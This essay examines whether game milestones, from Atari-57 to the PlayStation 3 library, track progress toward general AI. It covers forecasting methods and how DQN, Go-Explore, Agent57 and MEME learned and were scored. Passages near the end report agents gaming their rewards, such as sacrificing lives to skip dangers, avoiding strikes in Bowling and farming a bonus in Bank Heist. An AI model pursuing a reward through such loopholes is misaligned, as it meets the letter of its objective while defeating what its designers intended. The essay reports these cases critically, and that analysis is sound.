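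*Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog essay from Second Thoughts, gives chess and the bar exam as examples of tasks used as stand-ins for broader ability. GPT-4 could pass the bar exam although it lacked the memory and reliable reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. Good stand-ins tend to be small, closed tasks because those are easy to mark, but such tasks are also the most likely to have solutions that work nowhere else.

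According to the essay, a good milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, indicate real effects on the economy and society, relate directly to the question of interest, and have no degenerate solutions, meaning ones that meet the wording but miss the point. For example, a program called Racter "wrote" a book published in 1984, but the book was mostly amusing nonsense. The system with 500 separate networks would be a degenerate solution to the library milestone. Playing old console games has no direct economic effect and is only indirect evidence about general intelligence.

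The PlayStation 3 library has one advantage over tests based on real work, which is that it doesn't change in response to AI. If researchers measured the share of online freelance jobs that AI could do, people would stop advertising the jobs AI had taken over, and the share would stay low however good AI became. Second Thoughts found only two of its own proposals free of serious flaws: a top score in the Putnam mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

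People who favour game milestones sometimes accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts by deciding, after a program passes a test, that the test never required intelligence. The complaint is fair when critics object only after the result. It is less fair to Chollet, who published in 2019, before Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, and described the kind of test he would accept.

### Language models and the expected order

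Language models learned to write software and prove theorems while they still played simple games badly. A series of milestones that runs from Atari through PlayStation 3 to general AI suggests the opposite order, with AI mastering simple games well before it can do skilled professional work. Chess and the bar exam, by contrast, turned out to be easier for AI than the abilities they were taken to represent.

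In the study by Ying and colleagues, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for 100 games from short descriptions, then corrected it using automated tests and comments from human players. Seven leading models, including the related Claude Opus 4.5, then tried to play the games, but the best model scored 8.5% of the median person's score.

The 8.5% figure is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. Ying and colleagues first raised every score below 1% of the human median to 1%, since a single zero would make the whole result zero. With that minimum, a model that scored 20% on two-thirds of the games and nothing on the rest would get a geometric mean of about 7.4%, against an ordinary average of roughly 13%. With a minimum of 0.1%, its geometric mean would be about 3.4%. The 8.5% therefore depends partly on the choice of minimum, though the models'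 near-total failure on 30–40% of the games does not.

The study dates from February 2026. Newer models have improved sharply on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, so the gap may have narrowed, but the order of events would still be the reverse of what the milestones suggest.

Togelius and his co-authors attribute this to how language models are trained. As NYU Tandon describes their view, programming is a kind of game with clear rules, definite goals and quick feedback, and companies have trained the models on it extensively. The models have had little training on sequences of game states and actions.

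If training can produce skill at games without general intelligence, it can presumably produce skill at programming the same way. Models that program well but play games badly might then show only that developers trained them on programming and not on games. A sceptic who accepts this explanation can't easily cite those models as evidence that general intelligence can do without the abilities that games require.

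Language models show that an AI can write software without mastering games, but they don't prove that general AI can do without game mastery, unless they already are general AI. Learning a video game is one of the intellectual tasks that people can do, so an AI that was hopeless at every game could hardly be called general. Language models are a much stronger objection to the assumption that AI will master games before it transforms work. AI might transform many professions before it can finish Grand Theft Auto V, and anyone who relied on the game as an early warning would then get it after those changes had happened.

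### What weak play can reveal

Defenders of game milestones reply that the failures matter because games require abilities that language models lack and general AI would need, such as remembering what happened earlier, learning quickly and acting in real time. An assistant needs the first two as much as a player does, to remember a client's wishes for months or learn unfamiliar software in an afternoon.

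Ying and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Three people rated how heavily each game relied on each of seven abilities. The models did worst on games that relied on memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves. They came close to human scores mostly on games that relied heavily on just one ability, and did much worse as the number of abilities rose.

The models were also slow. The game paused every second while the model chose its next moves, and many models needed at least 20 minutes for two minutes of play. But slowness doesn't explain most of the low scores, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, where quick reactions hardly matter.

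A low score, however, may come from poor perception rather than poor planning. In *lmgame-Bench*, Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose aids for perception, memory and reasoning can be switched on or off separately. The weaknesses they found across 13 models included difficulty reading the state of the game from the screen. A model that can't tell where a ledge ends will fall off it, however well it plans. Poor play therefore shows that a model lacks some ability, but researchers need separate tests to identify which one.

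This reply keeps the milestone's original wording but uses it to rule out AIs that aren't general, rather than to prove that one is. Unlimited practice makes a pass weaker evidence of general intelligence, because the skill may come from the practice alone, but it makes a failure stronger evidence against it, because the AI had every chance to learn. The language models that Ying and colleagues tested had only two minutes with each game, so their failures are better evidence of how they handle new games than of what they could eventually learn.

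## The case for game milestones as forecasting evidence, and how they yield year estimates

A game milestone can help with forecasting even if reaching it proves nothing about general intelligence. Reaching it only has to be more likely when general AI is close than when it is far off. People who take this middle view can accept most of the sceptics' arguments about practice and shortcuts and still revise their dates for general AI when an AI masters a game.

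Games are useful forecasting milestones because they produce checkable scores and because AI should master some of them long before general AI arrives. Someone who predicts general AI for 2060 may wait decades for feedback. If she also predicts a date for AI mastering the Atari library, she finds out much sooner whether she tends to be too cautious. Katja Grace made this argument for AI Impacts in April 2020, after DeepMind announced Agent57. She wanted to use experts' predictions about early tasks to judge how far to trust their later ones, such as when AI will make all human labour obsolete. But she advised waiting for a few more results before reading much into Agent57's.

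Second Thoughts adds that milestones set in advance help people pick out real advances from constant announcements, but only if the wording is precise. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster looks back at a January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The result was more ambiguous on a closer look than the clear failure it had first seemed to be.

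There are at least four ways to get from a game milestone to a year.

### Asking experts

The Atari question that Grace was checking comes from a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Each of the 32 tasks went to a random subset of the researchers. Some estimated how many years it would take for the task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others estimated the probability that it would be feasible within a given number of years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

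Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The average can be a forecast that nobody holds. If one researcher gives AI a 90% chance of reaching a game milestone within ten years and another gives it 10%, the average reaches 50% at ten years, and that date becomes the group's forecast.

The answers also depend on the wording. Researchers who named years for given probabilities expected machines to outperform people at everything about 29% sooner than those who gave probabilities for given years, though both wordings should produce the same curve. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence about which wording is more accurate, so they averaged the two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a later survey in the series, used both wordings again and gave each participant only one to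 reduce confusion.

Another change of wording mattered much more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. That rose to 122 years when the question was about every occupation instead of every task, although the two questions are close to equivalent.

Even a perfect survey would only give one year for the game and another for general AI. To connect them, a forecaster has to assume that the experts make the same kind of mistake about both. If they gave a game ten years and it took five, someone might also halve the 45 years forecast for general AI and expect it in 22 or 23. But a single early result may be luck. Even if the experts' probabilities were exactly right, about three of the 32 tasks would become feasible before the year by which the experts gave them a 10% chance. This is a good reason to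 follow Grace's advice to wait for more results.

### Making the game a condition

A forecasting question can instead include the game in its definition of general AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four conditions for "weakly general" AI, a less demanding idea than general AI as a whole:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize.
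- It scores at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns that take common sense to interpret.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam.
- It learns Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

One unified system has to do all of this. For example, it should be able to report on its progress during the game or explain its reasoning on an exam problem. A package of unconnected programs doesn't count, which rules out the 500 separate game networks.

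The last condition to be met sets the date. The logic is sound if a general AI must be able to do each task. *AI Progress Measurement* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), an Electronic Frontier Foundation project, applied the same logic to a large collection of AI tests. It tagged a problem "agi" if most capable people can solve it, since a general AI must then be able to solve it too. General AI can't arrive before the last of these problems is solved, but it could arrive much later.

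The date by which a whole set of conditions is met is usually later than the date for any one of them. Suppose each of four conditions has a 50% chance of being met by 2035. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all four is 1/16, or about 6%. For an even chance of meeting all four, each would need a probability of about 84%. If the same advance in AI would satisfy all of them, the chance stays at 50%. A forecaster therefore has to judge how closely the conditions are connected, as well as how hard each one is.

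A single awkward condition can determine the answer, which weakens the case. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay on a personal website, argues that the Metaculus question "seems resolved in spirit" and remains open because of Montezuma's Revenge. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick also counted the Atari game as the only condition left. He credited the other three conditions to three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, so his count doesn't show that any one system had met all three.

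The Metaculus question also requires somebody to test such a system and announce the result, whereas Grace and colleagues had asked researchers to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do a task. No company earns much by exploring a 1980s platform game, so the Metaculus date depends partly on when somebody decides to run the test.

### Extrapolating from one console to the next

A more direct approach is to measure how much harder the next console's games are and estimate how long growth in computing power will take to make up the difference. The following calculation is the author's deliberately crude illustration, not a published forecast.

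A PlayStation 3 image has about 27 times as many pixels as an Atari image. Take five hours as a typical length for a PlayStation 3 game, which is 60 times as long as a five-minute Atari session. Multiplying the two (and keeping the decimals) gives a factor of about 1,650. If the computing power that researchers can use for one project grows fivefold each year, the waiting time is

log(1,650) / log(5) ≈ 4.6 years

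DeepMind published its 49-game results in early 2015, so AI should have mastered the PlayStation 3 library in late 2019.

The date depends far more on the growth rate of computing power than on the length of play, which makes little difference. Using the thirty-hour story of Grand Theft Auto V raises the factor to nearly 10,000, but the wait is only 5.7 years. If computing power only doubles each year, the original factor of 1,650 takes 10.7 years and the date moves to late 2025.

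More importantly, neither factor measures difficulty. Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge have the same number of pixels and the same five-minute limit, but DeepMind's agent excelled at Breakout and never scored in Montezuma's Revenge. The calculation leaves out what makes one game harder than the other, such as how rare the rewards are.

Pixel counts are also a poor guide to how much computing it takes to learn different games. A Go board has 361 points, about a twentieth of the 7,056 pixels in the shrunken Atari image that DeepMind's agent received. But Cannell estimates that training AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached professional level at Go, took about 125,000 times as much computing as training the Atari agent.

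Game length is also a poor measure of difficulty. A thirty-hour game that repeats one easy task needs little more skill than a five-minute version, but if an early decision matters at the end, the game may need abilities that five-minute games can't teach. Extra computing also can't make up for a missing method, such as a way to remember what happened ten hours ago. Even a correct calculation would only give a date for mastering the PlayStation 3 library, and there is no similar measure for the remaining step to general AI.

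### Updating a prior

The most careful way to use a milestone is to start with a probability for general AI, called a prior, and adjust it when the result comes in. The rule for doing so is Bayes' theorem. With G for "general AI arrives within ten years" and M for "AI has reached the milestone by now":

P(G given M) = P(G) × P(M given G) / P(M)

Suppose that, before considering a game milestone, a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. She thinks the milestone had a 60% chance of being reached by now if general AI is that close, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Out of 100 imagined worlds, general AI is close in 20, and the milestone has been reached in 12 of those. It has also been reached in 24 of the other 80. General AI is therefore close in 12 of the 36 worlds where the milestone has been reached, so learning that it has been reached raises her probability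 from 20% to about 33%.

If the milestone was equally likely in both cases, at 60% or any other figure, the probability stays at 20%, and even an impressive result is no evidence about the date. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 2 in the first example and 1 here.

The absence of a milestone is also evidence. With the original figures, 8 of the 20 worlds where general AI is close lack the milestone, as do 56 of the other 80. A forecaster who sees no milestone should therefore lower her probability that general AI is close from 20% to 8/64, or 12.5%. Someone who raises her estimate after each success but never lowers it after a failure will drift toward earlier dates whatever happens.

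To get a year, the forecaster spreads her prior over several periods:

| General AI arrives | Prior | Chance of milestone by now | After the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| In 10 to 30 years | 30% | 40% | 33% |
| Later or never | 50% | 24% | 33% |

Before the milestone, her probability reached 50% at 30 years. Afterwards, it reaches one-third at ten years and two-thirds at 30. If she spreads the middle third evenly over the years between, her median date is now 20 years away, a decade earlier than before.

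The arithmetic is reliable, but she had to guess the likelihoods. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* gives a reason to think the likelihoods are often nearly equal: AI researchers solve a domain when they focus on it, and skills carry over to others only some of the time. If so, the date of an Atari or Grand Theft Auto V success mostly depends on when a laboratory chose to work on that game. The Atari results would then largely reflect DeepMind's interest in Atari and provide little evidence about general AI.

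People may also be bad at estimating such likelihoods, and AI may not be much help yet. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested an earlier generation on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another is true, they did significantly worse. A milestone can be good evidence about general AI without helping to cause it, so it doesn't matter here that conditional forecasts don't show what causes what, though people choosing policies usually need to know that.

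Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. If two milestones are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 2, together they raise a 20% prior to 50%. But if the second follows almost automatically from the first, as when a method that mastered one shooter masters another, the probability should stay at about 33%, where it was after the first.

### The missing link

All four methods need a link from the game to general AI that they cannot supply. Correcting a survey assumes that experts who were wrong about games are wrong about general AI in the same direction. In a forecasting question, the writer creates the link by choosing the game as a condition. Extrapolating from console to console requires a final step from the last console to general AI. In Bayes' theorem, the link is the difference between the two likelihoods. Each method therefore depends on the disputed premise that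 skill at games goes together with the other abilities of a general AI.

In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuses people who expect general AI soon of a fallacy of composition, in which they see an AI excel at one kind of thinking and conclude that success at every other kind is imminent. He was writing about mathematics, where he thinks AI has two special advantages: software can check the answers, and developers can generate endless practice material with known answers. Games offer much the same advantages, so by his reasoning success at games should also carry over poorly to other kinds of thinking.

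His argument is strong against treating a game result as proof, but weaker against the middle view, which only needs a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1. Some advances that helped AI play games, such as better methods for learning from images, could also help elsewhere. A forecaster who believes this can adjust their estimate slightly without expecting general AI next year.

Adjusting too much is still a risk. Second Thoughts observes that progress on artificial problems such as chess and the bar exam often beat expectations, while self-driving cars kept falling short. If that pattern is general, experts who are too pessimistic about games may be too optimistic about work in the physical world. Halving all their timelines after an early Atari result would then make some of their forecasts worse.

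### Cannell's table of training computation

Cannell offered a different way to make the link in 2022. He proposed that the ability of a brain or a neural network depends mainly on how much computation went into training it:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations in each step and T is the number of training steps. For an animal, training means everything its brain does while it grows up. A honey bee has about a billion connections between its neurons, which he treats as acting 100 times a second, and it matures in about a million seconds. Multiplying these gives 10^17 operations. Because the same formula applies to brains and programs, he could put both in one table. These are some of its rows:

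| Brain or program | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| DeepMind's Atari agent | 4 × 10^15 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3, a language model of 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

The Atari agent comes between a roundworm and a honey bee. Cannell suspected that most people would rank its intelligence near that of a bee or perhaps a lizard, and VPT's near that of a cat. On this view, playing Atari games is an early point on a scale that ends with people, so a forecaster can estimate the remaining distance.

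In the table, a human brain uses 2.5 billion times as much training computation as the Atari agent. If training computation grows fivefold a year, as assumed in the console calculation, closing that gap takes about 13.4 years. Counting from the first Atari paper in December 2013, that gives the middle of 2027. But AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had already used over 100 times as much computation as the Atari agent, and starting from it gives early 2023. Cannell avoided choosing a starting point by extrapolating the trend in large training runs, allowing for slowing progress in hardware, and estimated that AI about as capable as people would arrive between 2026 and 2032.

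The Atari result doesn't determine Cannell's date, because the trend in computing would give the same range without that row. The row is a check on his theory, which implies AI about as capable as a honey bee between 2012 and 2016. The Atari agent fits that prediction if it is about as capable as a bee, but no test given to both shows this. A bee flies, finds food and gets home, and the agent can do none of these things. Cannell called the two only vaguely comparable.

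The forecast also assumes that designers use the computation well. Cannell's table includes the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum until 2022, which performed about 5,000 times as many operations as he assigns to a human brain but learned nothing. He limits his claim to flexible and efficient learning systems, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a new design qualifies. He thought general AI might need new algorithms, and argued that these are easier to find than the computing power to test them.

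Another assumption is that the human brain is a larger, longer-trained version of other primate brains, with no special design that AI would have to rediscover. Cannell argues that evolution had too little time to produce such a design after the human line split off. He also treats evolution's contribution to the brain as small, because a genome holds far less information than a grown brain. The size of that contribution matters under Chollet's definition of intelligence, because an animal with useful inborn knowledge needs less training to reach the same skill.

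The brain estimates are also uncertain, in most cases by about a factor of ten according to Cannell. With fivefold yearly growth, a tenfold error moves the date by only 1.4 years, and a thousandfold error moves it by 4.3. An error in the growth rate affects the date more, and growth trends can end abruptly. Cannell gives the example of processor clock speeds, which rose steadily until about 2006 and then stalled.

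Other forecasters have based their estimates on the brain and reached very different dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the best-known brain-based forecast, a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052. Cannell gave general AI a 75% chance by 2032. The two terms differ slightly in meaning, but most of the gap probably comes from different judgements about how much computation is needed and how soon it will be available. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected Cotra's method and expected AI sooner than she did.

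## Has the Atari 2600 library been mastered?

By the usual measure, AI has mastered the Atari 2600 library. In March 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, which scored above a human reference player on all 57 games in the Atari-57 benchmark. But Agent57 needed the equivalent of 41 years of practice on one of those games, and the reference player was far below the best in the world. The result also doesn't cover the other 440 or more games in the library.

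### How the 2015 agent learned

DeepMind's 2015 agent, DQN (short for deep Q-network), starts each game knowing how many actions are available but not what any of them does. Mnih and colleagues built it around Q(s, a), an estimate of how much reward the agent will collect from now on if it takes action a in situation s and plays well afterwards. An agent with accurate estimates needs no strategy beyond taking the action with the highest estimate.

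The situation s is a stack of the last four images the agent saw. A single image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, while four images show both. The network takes in the stack and outputs one number for each possible action, of which there are between 4 and 18 depending on the game.

DQN gives distant rewards less weight than near ones. Mnih and colleagues set its discount factor, γ, at 0.99, which means a reward's value is multiplied by 0.99 for each decision that passes before it arrives. The agent makes 15 decisions a second, so a point one second away counts for 0.86 and a point one minute away counts for about 0.0001. Rewards more than a minute away therefore have almost no effect on what it does.

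The estimates start out worthless. The agent improves them by comparing each one with a better-informed estimate made one step later. Suppose it takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′. The better-informed estimate, called the target, is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two:

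loss = (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²

Here θ stands for the current strengths of the network's connections, θ⁻ for an older copy of them, and "max" picks the highest estimate among the possible next actions a′.

Suppose the network estimates that moving the bat left in Breakout is worth 2. The ball then knocks out a brick for 1 point, and the network estimates that the best action in the new situation is worth 3. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, so training moves the estimate for going left from 2 toward 3.97. Over millions of such corrections, a reward raises the estimates for the actions that led up to it, including some from several seconds earlier.

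This kind of learning was more than 20 years old by then, but it tended to become unstable when researchers combined it with a neural network. Mnih and colleagues made two changes that kept it stable.

The first was to store the last million frames of experience and train on random samples from them. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and an agent that currently favors moving left would otherwise train almost entirely on situations at the left of the screen. The second was the older copy, θ⁻, which stays fixed for a while between updates. Without it, raising one estimate often raises the target too, so the target keeps moving away as the agent trains.

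To explore, the agent at first acts completely at random, and after a million frames it still makes one decision in ten at random. During training, Mnih and colleagues set every reward to +1 or −1 so that the same settings would work for games that score in ones and games that score in thousands.

DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games but reached the paper's human-level threshold on only 29. In Breakout it found the best strategy, which is to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind the bricks and destroys them. Its worst results came in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Gravitar.

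### Why rare rewards are hard

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid of 24 rooms and scores nothing until reaching a golden key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps to the key: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left and jump over an enemy, then climb a third ladder.

Random play almost never gets that far. As a rough illustration, suppose the route had just ten moments that each required one particular action out of 18. Random play would get all ten right about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. This exaggerates the difficulty of each moment, because a real player can recover from many mistakes, but the real route requires many more than ten decisions.

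The formula above shows why practice alone doesn't help. If the reward r is always zero, the network can reduce the loss to zero by estimating that every action is worth nothing. Those estimates fit the agent's experience perfectly but give the agent no basis for choosing one action over another. Even finding a reward by chance may not be enough. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that DQN occasionally reached a reward in Montezuma's Revenge but didn't learn to do so consistently.

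In Pitfall!, a jungle platform game, random exploration is more likely to lose points than to gain them, so many simple agents learn to stand still.

People don't have this trouble with the first room, because they see a key and guess that it is worth having. Researchers have mostly looked for methods that work without that knowledge.

### Returning to promising places

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) introduced one method, in which the agent keeps a record of the situations it has reached. An agent that explores at random from the start of a game usually dies before it gets back to the edge of what it has explored. Go-Explore instead returns to a promising situation without exploring on the way, and only then tries something new. The emulator makes this easy because a program can reload a saved position exactly. Once Go-Explore has found a route, a second stage trains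 a network to imitate it reliably.

Go-Explore scored over 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge without any knowledge of the game, almost four times the previous best. It averaged over 650,000 when its developers supplied some human knowledge. In *First return, then explore* (2020), the same group passed the human world record of 1.2 million points, with a score high enough to trigger a bug that rolls the score over.

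That is an impressive score, but no human player in these comparisons could reload a saved position. Mnih and colleagues had forbidden their tester to save or reload. The later paper includes a version that returns to its starting point by playing, but this version learned the dubious shortcut of sacrificing lives to get past dangers, because the game doesn't penalise a lost life. It then often reached the treasure room on its last life, when a bug in the emulator blocks the way to the next level, so the researchers had to end its games at the first death.

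*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos et al., 2022) also objects that Go-Explore groups situations as the same by shrinking the image in a way that is highly specific to Atari. Such a method might need a redesign for a game with a moving 3D camera.

### Rewarding novelty

The other method is to give the agent a second reward for seeing something new. Newness is hard to measure because the agent almost never sees exactly the same image twice. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) solved this with two extra networks. The first has fixed random connections and turns each image into a list of arbitrary numbers. The second is trained to predict those numbers. Its error shrinks on the kinds of image the agent has seen often and stays large on unfamiliar ones, so the error serves as a measure of novelty.

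"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports the first known method to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The method occasionally completed the first level.

By early 2020, several agents had passed the human reference on 51 or 52 of the 57 games, but not on the same ones. MuZero did extremely well in most games but no better than random play in Venture, a treasure-hunting game. An agent that seeks novelty in every game does worse in games where novelty is useless. Never Give Up, an agent built for exploration, played the snake-like game Surround at about the level of random play, although another agent played it perfectly.

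### What Agent57 added

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, started from Never Give Up and gave it a way to choose how much exploration each game needs. The agent maximizes

total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

where β sets how much it values novelty. The novelty reward combines a short-term and a long-term part, as *Never Give Up* (2020) describes. For the short-term part, the agent stores what it has seen during the current game and earns more for situations unlike those in the store. The store empties when a new game begins, so the agent has a reason to cross familiar rooms again on the way to new ones. The long-term part is the measure devised by Burda and colleagues, which fades over the whole of training. It multiplies the short-term part by a factor between 1 and 5, so that a room the agent has rarely seen in any game earns more.

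Besides exploration, agents also had to learn from delayed rewards. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. The agent receives its entire reward at the end of the run, so it has to work out that missing a gate near the top made the result worse. DQN's discount factor of 0.99 gives almost no weight to a penalty one minute away. A factor of 0.9999 preserves 91% of the penalty's weight, but using such a high factor in every game made training very unstable.

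Agent57 therefore learns 32 ways of playing at once, each with its own β and its own discount factor. Some seek novelty and give little weight to distant rewards, while others ignore novelty and give distant rewards more weight. Before each game, a controller picks one of the 32, mostly favouring those that have recently produced high scores but still trying the others. In Skiing, it quickly settled on giving distant rewards more weight. In several other games, it began with exploration and shifted toward scoring as training went on.

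Badia and colleagues also gave the game reward and the novelty reward separate networks, and used a toy example to show why. A coin lies in an empty room, and touching it earns one point and ends the round. An agent scores by going straight to the coin, but collects the most novelty by avoiding it and visiting everywhere else first. A single network had trouble learning both behaviors as the novelty reward grew. On ten especially hard Atari games, removing the separation lowered Agent57's performance by more than 20%.

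The full agent passed the human reference on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, which is about 2.6 years of play. The last six took much longer, and Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. That is around 180,000 times the tester's two hours. Many copies of the agent played at the same time, so the experiment didn't take decades.

Agent57 beat the human reference only narrowly in its weakest games. Its median score was 1,933% of the human reference, but its fifth-percentile score was only 117%. Each score is the highest average Agent57 reached during training. Machado and colleagues had criticised this way of reporting because it hides cases where an agent learns to play well and then gets worse. Badia and colleagues, who developed Agent57, wrote that the result "by no means marks the end of Atari research".

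### The same result with less practice

Two years later, Kapturowski and colleagues, also at DeepMind, cut the practice needed by a factor of 200. Their agent, MEME, passed the human reference score on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play per game. In Skiing, Agent57 had needed 721 times as much practice as MEME.

Part of the saving came from how MEME computes its training targets. Using an older copy of the network for this keeps training stable but delays the effect of a newly discovered reward. MEME uses the current network instead. To keep training stable, it skips a correction if the estimate is already far from the older copy's and the correction would push it further away. MEME also trains all its ways of playing on every piece of experience, whereas Agent57 trained only the one that had collected it.

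MEME's median score after a billion frames was 1,185%, lower than Agent57's, but it did about as well on its weakest games. Kapturowski and colleagues chose MEME's settings using eight of the same 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Skiing, so it is less clear how well those settings would work on games they weren't tuned for.

Like DQN and Agent57, MEME trains a separate network for each game. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a single network trained on many kinds of task, including controlling a real robot. Gato scored above the average human in 23 Atari games. When the researchers trained the same design on Atari alone, it beat the average human in 44 of 51 games. One network can therefore hold the skills for dozens of games, but this one learned them from the recorded play of specialist agents that had already practised. Those agents also scored below the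 human average in the remaining seven games.

### Memorising a predictable machine

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the original Arcade Learning Environment added none, so the same button presses always led to the same result. A program could get a high score by memorising a sequence of presses, without using the screen image.

Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately crude program called the Brute, which repeats the best sequence of actions it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. In an earlier test, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

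Their remedy, called sticky actions, gives the console a 25% chance at every frame of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. A player who watches the screen can correct for a delay of a frame or two, but a memorised sequence can't adapt. If the sequence contains 100 changes of action, the chance that all of them happen on time is about 3 in 10 trillion.

| Game | The Brute, predictable | The Brute, sticky | DQN, predictable | DQN, sticky |
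|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell sharply, while DQN's hardly changed. Across 60 games, Machado and colleagues saw lower scores for DQN and a simpler learning method in only three (Breakout, Gopher and Pong). Memorised sequences therefore don't explain DQN's success. They don't explain MEME's either, because when Kapturowski and colleagues repeated their experiment with sticky actions, MEME still passed the human reference on all 57 games, although it needed 505 million frames instead of 390 million.

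### A tester against the world's best

The human reference score matters more. The tester's games stopped after five minutes, but later researchers often let agents play for 30, as Kapturowski and colleagues did. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. If the human score comes from a five-minute game, an agent no better than the tester could appear six times as good.

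*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) compares agents with the human world record instead of the tester, using the records found for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median record is about 4,400%. On a scale where the record is 100%, the paper's best agent, an improved descendant of DQN, had a median score of 3.1% and beat the record in only four games.

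This was before Agent57. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) gives world records alongside the scores of later agents. These are the first ten games in alphabetical order, with a last column that puts random play at 0% and the record at 100%:

| Game | World record | Agent57 | Agent57 on the record scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 251,916 | 297,638 | 118% |
| Amidar | 104,159 | 29,660 | 28% |
| Assault | 8,647 | 67,213 | 795% |
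| Asterix | 1,000,000 | 991,384 | 99% |
| Asteroids | 10,506,650 | 150,855 | 1% |
| Atlantis | 10,604,840 | 1,528,842 | 14% |
| Bank Heist | 82,058 | 23,072 | 28% |
| Battle Zone | 801,000 | 934,135 | 117% |
| Beam Rider | 999,999 | 300,510 | 30% |
| Berzerk | 1,057,940 | 61,508 | 6% |

Agent57 beat the record in three of these games, and MEME beat it in two. Agent57's median across the ten games is about 29%, which suggests a large improvement on the agents of 2019, although ten games are a small sample. Agent57 still fell far short of the best human players in most of them.

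The comparison with records is unfair to the agents in some ways. People set many of the records over several hours, and Toromanoff and colleagues note that nobody could reach them within the agents' 30-minute limit. When they removed the limit, their best agent beat four records instead of one. In Asterix, the score counter resets to zero at a million, so an agent that scored 999,999 is counted as falling one point short of the record.

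But time limits don't account for everything. Toromanoff and colleagues watched their agents play and found habits that no good human player would have. In Bowling, the agent avoided strikes. Training cut every reward to 1, so a strike was worth no more than a single pin, and the agent did better by knocking the pins down one at a time. In River Raid, it shot fuel containers for points instead of collecting them, and soon ran out of fuel. In Bank Heist, it spent the whole game changing levels to collect a bonus that reappeared each time. Agent57 corrects the fault seen in Bowling because it compresses large rewards instead of cutting them all to the same size.

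*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also concludes that agents are far from superhuman. Its standard is stricter than beating the record, because it also requires a superhuman agent to learn faster than people. None of the agents discussed here comes close to meeting that standard. Even MEME needed weeks of play, while the tester had two hours.

World records are the right standard for calling an agent "superhuman", a word researchers have used too freely, but they are too high for the Atari milestone. Bellemare and colleagues asked for general competency, and most people who are competent at a game score far below its world record. The score of a tester with two hours of practice is a reasonable, if slightly low, bar for competency.

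### 57 games and the rest of the library

Passing all 57 games in Atari-57 does not rule out a couple of dozen failures in the rest of the library. Even if the 57 games were a random sample, a method that failed on 5% of the library, or about 25 games, would have about a 5% chance of passing all 57.

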